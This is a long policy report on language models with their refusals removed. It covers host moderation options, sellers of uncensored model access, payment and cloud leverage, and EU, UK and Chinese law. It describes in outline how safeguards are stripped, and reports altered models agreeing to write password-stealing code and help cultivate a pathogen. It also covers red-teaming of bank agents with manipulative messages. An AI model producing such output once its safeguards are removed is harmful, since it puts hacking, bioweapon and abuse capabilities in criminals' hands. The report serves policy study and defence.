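In the last part of the study, they set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 sorted the requests by type, with a human check on a sample. Of all the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture (about 61% of all requests). In 95% of those cases the person was a woman. Roughly 50 of the sexual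 requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. A higher share is plausible for Spaces that openly offer nudity, but less certain for image editing as a whole. The study counted people twice if they got an error and tried again with different wording, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would show how many people were involved. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the study is much better evidence of use than a download count, which doesn't separate individual requests.

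Hugging Face has far more control over a Space running on its own servers than over a downloaded model, but it has reportedly said that it has no technical means of checking every prompt and picture on the site. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US senator Maggie Hassan asked what the company had tried and what had prevented it from checking them. A single filter may be hard to build because each Space is a separate program written by its author. Hugging Face could instead require popular image-editing Spaces to use a ready-made image checker, as most of the few Spaces that checked their images did.

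### A new owner

Hugging Face may soon have more money for moderation. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

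In its announcement, Nvidia lists safety and model evaluation among the things it could help improve, but makes no commitment about refusal-removed models. It promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform and support open-weight models "from every model builder". Nvidia has published more than 500 models there and sells the hardware on which people run them, so it has little commercial reason to make the platform much more restrictive. But it would have a larger reputation to protect. If it tightened the rules, this would affect most of the public supply of altered language models.

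### Seven options for a host

The options differ in what they would cost legitimate users and how easily an uploader could get around them.

| Option | How a host would detect a breach | Legitimate work affected | Main way around it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all refusal-removed models | Labels and test prompts | Red-teaming, filter testing, adult fiction | Dropping the label | Apparently no major host |
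| Ban by stated purpose | Titles, descriptions and documentation | Authorised hacking tests | Rewording the page | Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Stricter rules for capable base models | Declared ancestry and file size | Advanced security research | Hiding the ancestry | Apparently not as a formal rule |
| Identity checks before download | Copies without the check | Anonymous or urgent research | Getting a copy from someone else | Some uploaders set conditions; no major host appears to check identity |
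| Removal from search | The same signs as for a ban | Little, though models become harder to find | Outside lists and direct links | The social network X blocked some searches in 2024 |
| Tracing known files and their descendants | Fingerprints and records of ancestry | Little, if the list is accurate | Changing the file | Civitai uses fingerprints to identify models |
| Action against large redistributors | Public account pages | Conversion of ordinary models | New or smaller accounts | Unclear; one large account disappeared |

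A ban on the whole category would be hard to apply. Once uploaders stopped using words like "uncensored", the host would have to test models with harmful prompts, as Lin and colleagues did with 84 of them. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that someone had removed a model's refusals, because base models and some ordinary chat models also rarely refuse, so the host would have to test the original too and compare the two. Uploads of these models peaked in early 2026 at between 879 and 1,077 a month, by 10a Labs' count, and testing the largest ones could be expensive. The ban would also treat a novelist's small model the same as a GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for ransomware, and the evidence that small models add much harm is too weak to justify that.

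Banning by stated purpose avoids this problem and takes much less staff time, since a moderator can read a title in seconds. But it also gives uploaders a reason to be less candid, because a security tester who describes a tool accurately could have it removed, while a criminal could upload the same file under a vague name. The rule still makes such models harder to find, because people search for words like "offensive". A host could make the rule harder to evade by considering linked websites and technical support as well as the title, as GitHub does. That would take more staff time, and staff would need clear examples to avoid repeating the inconsistencies of October.

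### Stricter rules for the most capable models

A host could keep a list of base models that independent testers, such as CAISI or AISI, have found capable of serious attacks. It would then review or gate altered versions of those models and leave the rest alone. Most hobbyists would notice little difference, since 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found were built on models with three to eight billion weights.

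For now, detection would be fairly easy. 10a Labs identified the base model's country or region of origin for about 94% of repositories, mostly from what their pages disclosed. Once origin triggered a restriction, uploaders would have more reason to hide it, but they would still have to upload a large file. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights take up 640 gigabytes. A compressed copy is smaller, but few accounts upload files even that large, so a moderator could check each one by hand.

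Restricting only the altered versions would do little to prevent hacking, because the original GLM-5.3 would remain available and its safeguards are already easy to get past. A consistent rule would cover the original too, but Hugging Face would then be restricting a major developer's own release, which fits badly with Nvidia's promise to support models from every builder. Restricting altered versions would achieve more for an equally capable model with stronger refusals, because removing those refusals would make a larger difference.

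The threshold would also need frequent updates. GLM-5.3 took full control of some programs in Anthropic's tests, while GLM-5.2, released a few months earlier, never did. If much smaller models reach the same level, file size will no longer be a useful clue and the restriction will affect far more people. Security researchers would need quick approval, because an investigator responding to an attack can't wait a week for an account review.

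### Identity checks and removal from search

With a gated model, the uploader or the host decides who may download it. The altered GLM-5.3 that stayed up in October was only weakly gated, because users just had to accept conditions. That creates a record of which accounts downloaded the file, but not of who holds those accounts or why they want it. A stronger version would require proof of identity or affiliation with a university, company or security team, at least for the most capable models.

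Identity checks would block less of the useful work than a ban would. A red team that tests commercial filters could register once and keep working. The checks would burden researchers without an institution more, along with people who can't safely identify themselves to an American company and anyone who wants privacy. The host would also have to protect a list of people who had downloaded unrestricted models, and an intruder stole credentials from Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

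One approved user could still share the file with everyone else. The host would therefore have to apply the same conditions to copies on its own platform, including compressed ones. Otherwise, people could avoid the check by downloading a re-uploaded copy, as they can with the original developers' gates.

Removing models from search is milder. Researchers with a link could still download them, and people browsing for a chatbot wouldn't come across them by accident. A case from May 2025 suggests how this might work. Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

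Someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the new copies, but the organisers built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and follow a link to its replacement. Removing models from search results would probably fail against an organised community for the same reason, though it would still deter people who didn't know about such a website. It would have almost no effect on someone who uses a single Ollama command to install a model they already know.

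### Recognising copies

The website's search box accepted a model's SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names. Civitai used hashes to identify its models, and researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models' hashes. With that list, Hugging Face could have checked uploads for exact copies, even those with meaningless names. A host could use the same method to find exact copies of a refusal-removed model it had already decided to ban.

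A hash only matches exact copies of a file. Changing a single number in the file or compressing the model produces a different hash. Since most refusal-removed repositories hold compressed copies, a list of hashes of the uncompressed originals would miss many of them. The host could add the hash of each popular compressed file, but someone could easily make another with a different hash.

Tracing ancestry could catch more of these models. The host could follow the links that uploaders provide between a model and its derivatives, then compare the weights of suspicious files that have no link. Lin and colleagues have shown that such relationships help identify models that keyword searches miss. Comparing every model with every other would be impractical, but a host with a short list of restricted models would need far fewer comparisons. Moderators could use ancestry to choose which files to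 examine, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had removed refusals, because people also adapt the same base models for translation or medical work.

### Working with large redistributors

Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies, so a host can affect many files by dealing with a few accounts. Deleting those accounts would also remove useful files that have nothing to do with refusal removal, because the largest redistributors convert ordinary models too. So does the fourth-largest, a community of about 4,000 members that adapts models for Apple computers.

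A host could instead let converters keep their accounts if they agreed to skip restricted models. Once someone had built a shared list of these models, automated converters could easily check it before processing a request. Hugging Face's policy already forbids "excessive or irrelevant data" in repositories, so the company may have some leverage over accounts that upload thousands of files. But a clear rule would be better than applying a storage rule to conversions. Smaller accounts could take over the conversions, though they might not match the largest account's speed or its system for taking requests.

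### Would the models just move elsewhere?

The main objection to these measures is that strict hosts will push models to places with no moderation. Supporters of unrestricted models are already preparing for this, as the Heretic project did with its mirror and peer-to-peer releases. Chinese platforms also already carry copies of many models.

Researchers can count altered models because most of them are on Hugging Face, often accurately labeled. If these models moved to private groups, investigators would lose much of that information, and users would find it harder to tell whether a file was genuine or contained malware. A host that leaves a model up can at least watch the account and see how popular the model becomes.

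But the objection assumes that most of the models and their users would follow. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. An organised community with hundreds of active members and a bulk-upload tool was trying to save them, but it had put only a little over 5,000 on Hugging Face when 404 Media reported on the effort, apparently about a tenth of the collection at most. Others may have survived elsewhere or reappeared later, and people probably saved the most popular ones first, so use may have fallen by less than nine-tenths.

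The models also moved to Hugging Face, another large, free and convenient host, so Civitai's users didn't need a hidden network. If the two companies had shared their lists of hashes, users would have had to alter the files or upload exact copies somewhere less convenient. Displacement is therefore partly a result of hosts acting alone, and each additional host that refuses a model makes it harder to find another that is equally easy to use.

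The growth in applications after Ollama made installation easier suggests that convenience matters a great deal for these models. So does the AI Forensics experiment, in which people sent sexual requests to free tools that needed no installation and weren't advertised for that purpose. Neither proves that less convenient access would reduce harm. A determined hacking group will tolerate a slow download, and it may be more dangerous than a thousand casual users. Restrictions by hosts are more likely to stop people acting on impulse, such as someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, than people who have planned an attack.

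Removing a model from a hosting platform is also more effective when the model is large. A model small enough to run on a laptop spreads easily through torrents, as GPT-4chan did, so removing it from a host will mostly inconvenience people. Sharing a 640-gigabyte model through torrents takes volunteers with plenty of storage and bandwidth, and running it takes expensive hardware. Many people who wanted to use an altered GLM-5.3 would therefore have to rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model.

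## What changes when a company sells access to these models?

A company that sells access to a refusal-removed model runs it on its own servers and handles every request, so it can check who its customers are, filter their requests, keep records and close accounts. Nobody has these controls over a person running a downloaded copy. Sellers don't have to use them, though. Abliteration.ai, the best-documented seller, blocks two kinds of text, stores no prompts by default and doesn't routinely check identities. For now, Abliteration.ai mainly makes a very capable altered model easier to use. But sellers need payment firms and cloud providers, which could impose stricter rules on them.

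### A file and a service

A company that sells answers from the altered Larkspur deals with users every time they send a request and can stop answering at any point, while a company that offers the model as a file deals with each user only once, at the download.

The seller can also run a filter that checks requests before they reach Larkspur and answers before they reach the customer. Removing Larkspur's refusals doesn't affect this filter, and customers can't switch it off because it runs on the seller's machines. The seller could therefore let Larkspur write crime fiction or test a client's network, but still block instructions for making nerve agents. The filter would make mistakes, as filters on closed services do.

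A seller can change its filter within hours. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that businesses and governments took sites offline while they installed the fix. A seller could have blocked requests to attack those flaws until most sites were safe, though this would have made it harder for people to test their own sites. Nobody could have blocked such requests on copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

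A seller that keeps logs can detect misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. Someone might split an attack into a dozen steps that each look harmless, and the seller could notice the pattern by comparing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as a reason for safeguards that work across several interactions.

A seller may not know who its customers are. The service unbottled.ai advertises 128 models on its home page, *Uncensored AI Chat*, 15 of them uncensored or abliterated. Visitors can start with up to 20 free credits without signing up.

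### What Abliteration.ai controls

Abliteration.ai markets its service to security teams, machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and staff who handle abuse on online platforms. SC World, summarising a TechCrunch report, quotes a founder it identifies only as Devon, who said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. The company reports strong demand for testing the kind of AI agents that banks use, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). A tester can have the altered model write manipulative messages and see whether any get a bank's agent to do something unauthorised.

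On 23 October, in the same week as the PHP disclosures, the company added a cheaper model, an altered version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It recommended the model to "defenders", but attackers could also use it to save money.

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can add further rules through an optional layer called Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. In examples on the company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the gateway refuses to help someone harass a coworker but allows a request for code to exploit a known software flaw because the customer's policy permits authorised security work.

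The customer writes that policy. A bank can use it to stop its own staff from misusing the model, but a criminal who opened an account could write permissive rules or leave the gateway off. A request for exploit code doesn't prove that the target's owner has agreed to the attack. The gateway also logs its decisions. According to *LLM governance / policy control plane*, the log includes the categories a request triggered and any user identifiers the customer supplies. It leaves out the text of the request, and only customers on enterprise plans can export it.

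The company doesn't require standard identity checks. It argues that they are a poor way to tell legitimate users from abusive ones, and warns against barriers that would shut out smaller providers. Identity checks do make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, and they give investigators somewhere to start, even though they can't show what a customer plans to do. Card payments provide some of the same information, although the company also offers a free trial.

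In *Zero Retention*, a statement dated January 2026, the company says it keeps token counts, request times, error codes and billing details, but not prompts, answers or images. If someone used the service to plan an attack, the police could probably learn when the account was active, how much text it processed and who paid, but not what the person asked. Not keeping prompts also protects honest customers, since a security tester's prompts may describe a client's weaknesses in detail.

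By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers who want it to keep nothing must get approval and accept extra requirements, whereas Abliteration gives everyone this privacy automatically. Abliteration acknowledges in its FAQ, *Zero data retention vs no training vs ephemeral processing*, that other companies may store prompts to detect abuse.

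Businesses don't always accept such logging. Anthropic required companies using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, then agreed to soften the rule. But monitoring may be compatible with privacy. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system for detecting risks across several interactions without breaking its promise not to retain customers' content. A small seller might struggle to build something similar.

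When TechCrunch tested Abliteration's limits, the model agreed to write Python code for stealing passwords from Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright. Wright doesn't report whether the code worked or the advice was sound. The company says it can block text about self-harm, so it could presumably try to block requests about pathogens too. SC World reports that the company is working on preventing violence.

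### Venice.ai and the model it published

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, by 10a Labs' count. One of the models with refusals removed, Venice Uncensored 1.1, costs 20 cents per million input tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

The Mistral model that Venice commissioned has 24 billion weights and reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Its weights are public, and redistributors have put 73 copies on Hugging Face, so anyone whose account Venice closed could download one and keep using the model. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight is about 12 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good home computer. Abliteration doesn't offer its altered GLM-5.3 for download, so it can cut off access to that version, but other people have published their own altered versions.

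10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either Venice's API or the commissioned model. They include coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals used. The study doesn't separate projects that send requests to Venice from those that run their own copy of the model, so it is unclear how many of them Venice could shut out. 10a Labs also didn't examine whether Venice checks its customers, logs their requests or filters the answers from its uncensored models.

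Outsiders can read Abliteration's policies but can't easily verify that the company follows them. The number of accounts each company has closed for misuse would be better evidence of enforcement, but neither appears to publish it.

### Payment firms and cloud providers

Running GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware, so a seller must eventually charge for answers. In its *Trust Center*, Abliteration names Stripe as its payment processor and says that "major cloud providers" host the service, without naming them. Any of these companies could require Abliteration to check users' identities or block certain requests, and could stop serving it if it refused.

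Payment firms have forced changes at Civitai, which hosts image models and also charges people to generate pictures on its servers. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. It also lost the ability to take card payments that month because its processor would not support a site with explicit AI-generated images. The processors could act without a court ruling that any particular model was illegal.

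Users moved some of the banned models to Hugging Face, where payment firms had less influence because downloads are free. But people who found the files there could no longer run them in Civitai's image generator and had to use their own computer or another service. The payment firms' pressure disrupted the paid service more than it limited access to the files.

This suggests payment firms could have considerable influence over Abliteration, which sells only the service. It might look for another processor or accept cryptocurrency, but either choice could deter the banks and large companies it wants as customers.

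Cloud providers can also set rules. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers of its AI service to develop malware or to "circumvent safety measures built into models", and the company may suspend or close an account immediately. Because these terms cover the AI service, they may not apply to someone who rents an ordinary server and installs an altered model on it. A cloud provider may also have no routine way of knowing what a customer runs on a rented server, though it could more easily identify a seller that advertises its altered models on a public website.

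Pressure on one seller may send its customers to another. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* describes a service that passes each request to one of several sellers and can switch automatically to another. Its catalogue lists altered versions of GLM-5.3 from multiple providers under one name. If Stripe made one provider check its customers, users could choose another with little or no change to their software. Stripe would achieve more by applying the same rule to every seller it serves, including the router.

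Payment firms also have their own priorities. At Civitai they objected to sexual images, some of which were legal, rather than to assistance with hacking or biological weapons. A processor that treated Venice the same way might make it drop its erotic role-play and image models but ignore a model that writes exploits. A seller that loses its processor may also have no independent body to appeal to, even if everything it sells is legal. Payment firms would be better suited to enforcing a narrow rule that someone else wrote, such as a requirement to verify customers before selling them advanced hacking tools.

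### Who gains from paid access?

Few small security teams own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. If they buy access from Abliteration, they can keep software they wrote for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and change little more than the web address it sends requests to. They can also order thousands of labelled harmful examples that a model with its refusals intact might decline to write, and use them to train a filter.

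For some work, a downloaded model file is better than paid access. Researchers can examine the model's weights and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A company investigating a break-in can keep its stolen passwords on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Abliteration's customers have to trust the company's promise not to store what they send. SC World reports that some security firms find tools like Abliteration's valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

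Critics worry about who else will use these models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert whom TechCrunch interviewed, compared altered models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

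The critics have the stronger case against Abliteration as it operates now. GLM-5.3 is too large for most people to run at home, but the company lets anyone with a web browser use it. A skilled criminal group may gain little, because it can rent servers, run an altered copy itself and avoid leaving billing records with Abliteration. People with a motive but no technical skill gain much more, and they are also the people restrictions on downloads would be most likely to stop.

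Paid access would be easier to defend if the seller supervised it. Before providing the unrestricted model, a seller could verify a customer's employer, ask for proof that the customer's client had authorised an attack, and agree to keep logs for a limited time. Established security firms could probably meet these conditions easily, since they already sign contracts with their clients, but independent researchers would find it harder. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for obligations to extend to companies that run models for others. As long as the checks remain voluntary, a seller that introduces them risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

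## What do the laws of the EU, the UK and China require?

Removing a language model's refusals does not appear to be an offence in itself in the EU, the UK or China. EU law places duties on developers, especially those with the most capable models. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on such duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The EU and the UK have both passed stricter rules against tools for making sexual images, and the EU's rules began to apply on 2 December 2026. China requires AI systems to refuse certain questions, but mainly when a company offers them to the public as a service.

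### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a model with about one billion weights typically takes that many, so the eight-billion-weight Larkspur would almost certainly qualify.

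The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU, so it covers Alibaba and Z.ai.

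Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last three duties if they publish the weights and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. None of the five duties requires a model to refuse anything, so Larkspur's developer could publish it with no refusals and still comply.

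The exemption may discourage developers from protecting refusals in their licences. Unlike Apache 2.0, Llama 4's licence bans people from removing safety measures. Such a ban restricts how people may modify the model, so a licence that contains one might not count as open source.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

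An industry Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter treats how easily people can remove a model's guardrails as a source of risk in itself. Under this chapter, developers should test a model with the skill and effort a realistic attacker would apply, and choose safeguards that withstand further training as well as jailbreaks, taking into account how they plan to release the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't assume that users will leave the refusals in place.

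Read strictly, the code would rule out some open releases, because safeguards added after training don't reliably survive hostile retraining. It is unclear whether regulators will read it that strictly. The code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a provider that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in another way.

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities have had the power to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that about three weeks later the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. Uuk also said that Axel Voss, a member of the European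 Parliament, had criticised the enforcement as too weak. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so these rules do not yet apply to many of the models that people now alter.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

If removing refusals made someone a provider, more than a thousand modifiers might have duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address when a modifier becomes a provider. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for a significant change is that it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

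Suppose Larkspur's original training took 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²³. A modifier who runs one processor for an hour at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/230,000 of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take that processor about 26 years.

A modifier often won't know how much computing power the original developer used. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards reportedly cost about $1,200. If that paid for 600 hours on the same kind of processor, at $2 an hour, the work took about 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than 3% of the lower threshold and about 0.03% of the higher one.

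Even adding dangerous knowledge can take very little computing power. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on biology related to bioweapons, each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations at the speed assumed here. The threshold measures how much computing power a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

A regulator could try to rely on the broader test instead, because removing refusals could increase the systemic risk, particularly if the model had strong refusals and strong hacking skills. CMS describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, which would allow this argument. The Commission's FAQ makes the argument harder, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third threshold as the test. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's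 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so modifiers face little risk of enforcement for now.

Such a high threshold makes sense because most people who modify models want to translate text, write stories or sort medical records, and a lower threshold would burden them with paperwork. The paperwork would also achieve little, because a modifier who does become a provider generally has to document only the change and any new training data, and most refusal-removed models are already labelled as such in their titles.

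The Commission could revise its guidelines without a new law. It could, for example, treat removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk as a significant change, regardless of how much computing power the removal took. That would affect a few altered versions of the most capable models, but not hobbyists who work with small models. The revision would matter most for companies that sell access to the altered versions, because they are easier to identify than pseudonymous modifiers.

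### The EU's ban on "nudification" systems

The EU has been stricter with AI that makes sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so there has been almost no time to enforce it.

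A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the rule by offering a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly makes such material without "significant technical modification". The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and filtering outputs. EU law therefore gives developers of image systems a reason to include refusals, although they may choose other safeguards instead.

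The words "significant technical modification" could matter a great deal for open models. Suppose a company publishes an image generator that refuses to undress people, and someone else removes the refusal in ten minutes with a free tool. If a court considers this a significant modification, the original company has probably done enough. If not, the company should have foreseen it and needed a sturdier safeguard. Under the introductory text, developers should anticipate attempts to bypass safeguards without such a modification. Any later correction should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. The text gives open-source releases as an example, apparently because nobody can recall a downloaded file.

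Someone who uploads an altered model may fall outside the ban. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act generally treats weights alone as a model, which becomes part of a system once someone adds an interface. A hobbyist could also argue that they haven't placed the model on the market, because that means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. These arguments are much weaker for someone who runs a public undressing tool, and weaker still for someone who charges for it.

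The ban doesn't mention hosts. A platform that only stores someone else's file has not normally placed a system on the market. An image-editing Space on Hugging Face is a harder case, because Hugging Face supplies the servers but someone else wrote the program. The author is the more obvious provider. The regulation calls for more monitoring by providers who keep control of a system through a website, but it does not specify whether a company in Hugging Face's position is such a provider.

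Users break the rule only if they intend to make the forbidden material. They may use a system with poor safeguards for lawful purposes, and an accidental image is not a breach. The Act calls users with legal duties "deployers", and its definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would therefore fall under national criminal law rather than this ban.

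The ban mostly does not affect text models with their refusals removed, because it covers images, video, audio and similar material, and the EU's definition of child sexual abuse material is largely visual. The regulation also protects testing whether systems comply with the ban on child abuse material, where national law allows such testing. These tests can require people to try to produce illegal content.

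### What a host must do after a complaint

Hosts have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company that stores users' files isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. Anyone can send it a notice that identifies a file and explains why it is illegal. The host must review the notice carefully and tell the sender what it decided. The Act bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store.

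Whether content is illegal depends on other laws. A notice that Larkspur no longer refuses requests wouldn't oblige Hugging Face to remove it, because no EU law forbids such a model. A notice about a tool for making fake nude images of a named politician would be much stronger, but the host might still have to consider whether the tool is an AI system and whether its uploader acted commercially. The ban adds a rule about the systems that make sexual deepfakes. In a paper supporting it, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, argued that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how these deepfakes spread on platforms.

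The Digital Services Act also generally requires a host that removes an EU user's file to give that user clear reasons, even if the file broke only the host's own terms. This could help a modifier who doesn't understand why Hugging Face took down one altered version of GLM-5.3 and left up another. Outsiders could learn the rule from those reasons only if the uploader or the host published them.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Commission does not appear to have designated Hugging Face as one of these platforms. If it did, it could ask how Hugging Face's search function and download rules contribute to harm, without first showing that any particular model was illegal.

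### Who pays for the harm?

Someone harmed by an altered model may find it hard to get compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. Jahangir reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, is among those who want new rules to fill the gap.

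The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover some cases. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who sells access to a model could therefore face a claim, while a hobbyist who gave away the same model probably would not.

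The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury, property damage and lost data. If a criminal used Larkspur to trick a pensioner out of her savings, the directive wouldn't cover her loss because it would be purely financial. She would have to rely on ordinary national law and prove who was at fault.

### The UK's offences

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has created criminal offences for tools with particular purposes. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so a file of weights would count. The offence doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the file.

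The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), but this offence takes effect only on a date that ministers choose. In late August, the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

The offence covers things that someone made or adapted for this purpose. It would cover an image model that a modifier trained on abuse material, but probably not a general image model that can also produce such pictures, or a chat model without refusals. A prosecutor might use the model's name, its training data or the modifier's messages to prove the purpose. A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This could protect a redistributor who converts thousands of files automatically, but a title describing the model's purpose would make the defence much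 harder to use.

A host that unknowingly stores a generator doesn't commit the offence if it removes the file promptly after finding out. The offence also applies to acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, but this provision doesn't cover an American who modifies models in America. Directors can be personally liable if they agreed to their company's offence.

British law treats fake intimate images of adults in a similar way. *Purported intimate image generators*, another section of the same Act, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating them. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October 2026. Creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to, is already an offence under provisions that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*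 brought into force on 6 February 2026. Those offences apply whatever software a person uses, so police don't have to show that anyone altered a model.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 could apply to some hacking models. Under the Act, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that someone use it to break into computers, or to supply it believing that someone is likely to. A modifier who advertised an altered GLM-5.3 to ransomware gangs would run a serious legal risk, but one who released it for authorised security testing would have a much better defence, even if criminals also downloaded it.

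The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to platforms with links to the UK on which users can share content, wherever the company is based. The Act's definition of "content" includes data of any kind, so it probably covers Hugging Face. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use them for illegal content, and must remove such content when they become aware of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In November 2026, Ofcom proposed tougher rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

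As in the EU, these duties apply only to illegal content, and a text model with its refusals removed generally isn't illegal. Companies that sell access to such models may have more duties. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act requires AI chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content. If that applies to small sellers too, a company like Abliteration.ai would need some filters to serve British customers.

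### China's rules on refusals

China comes closest to requiring refusals. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. These companies must prevent their services from generating prohibited content, which ranges from obscene material to calls for overthrowing the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

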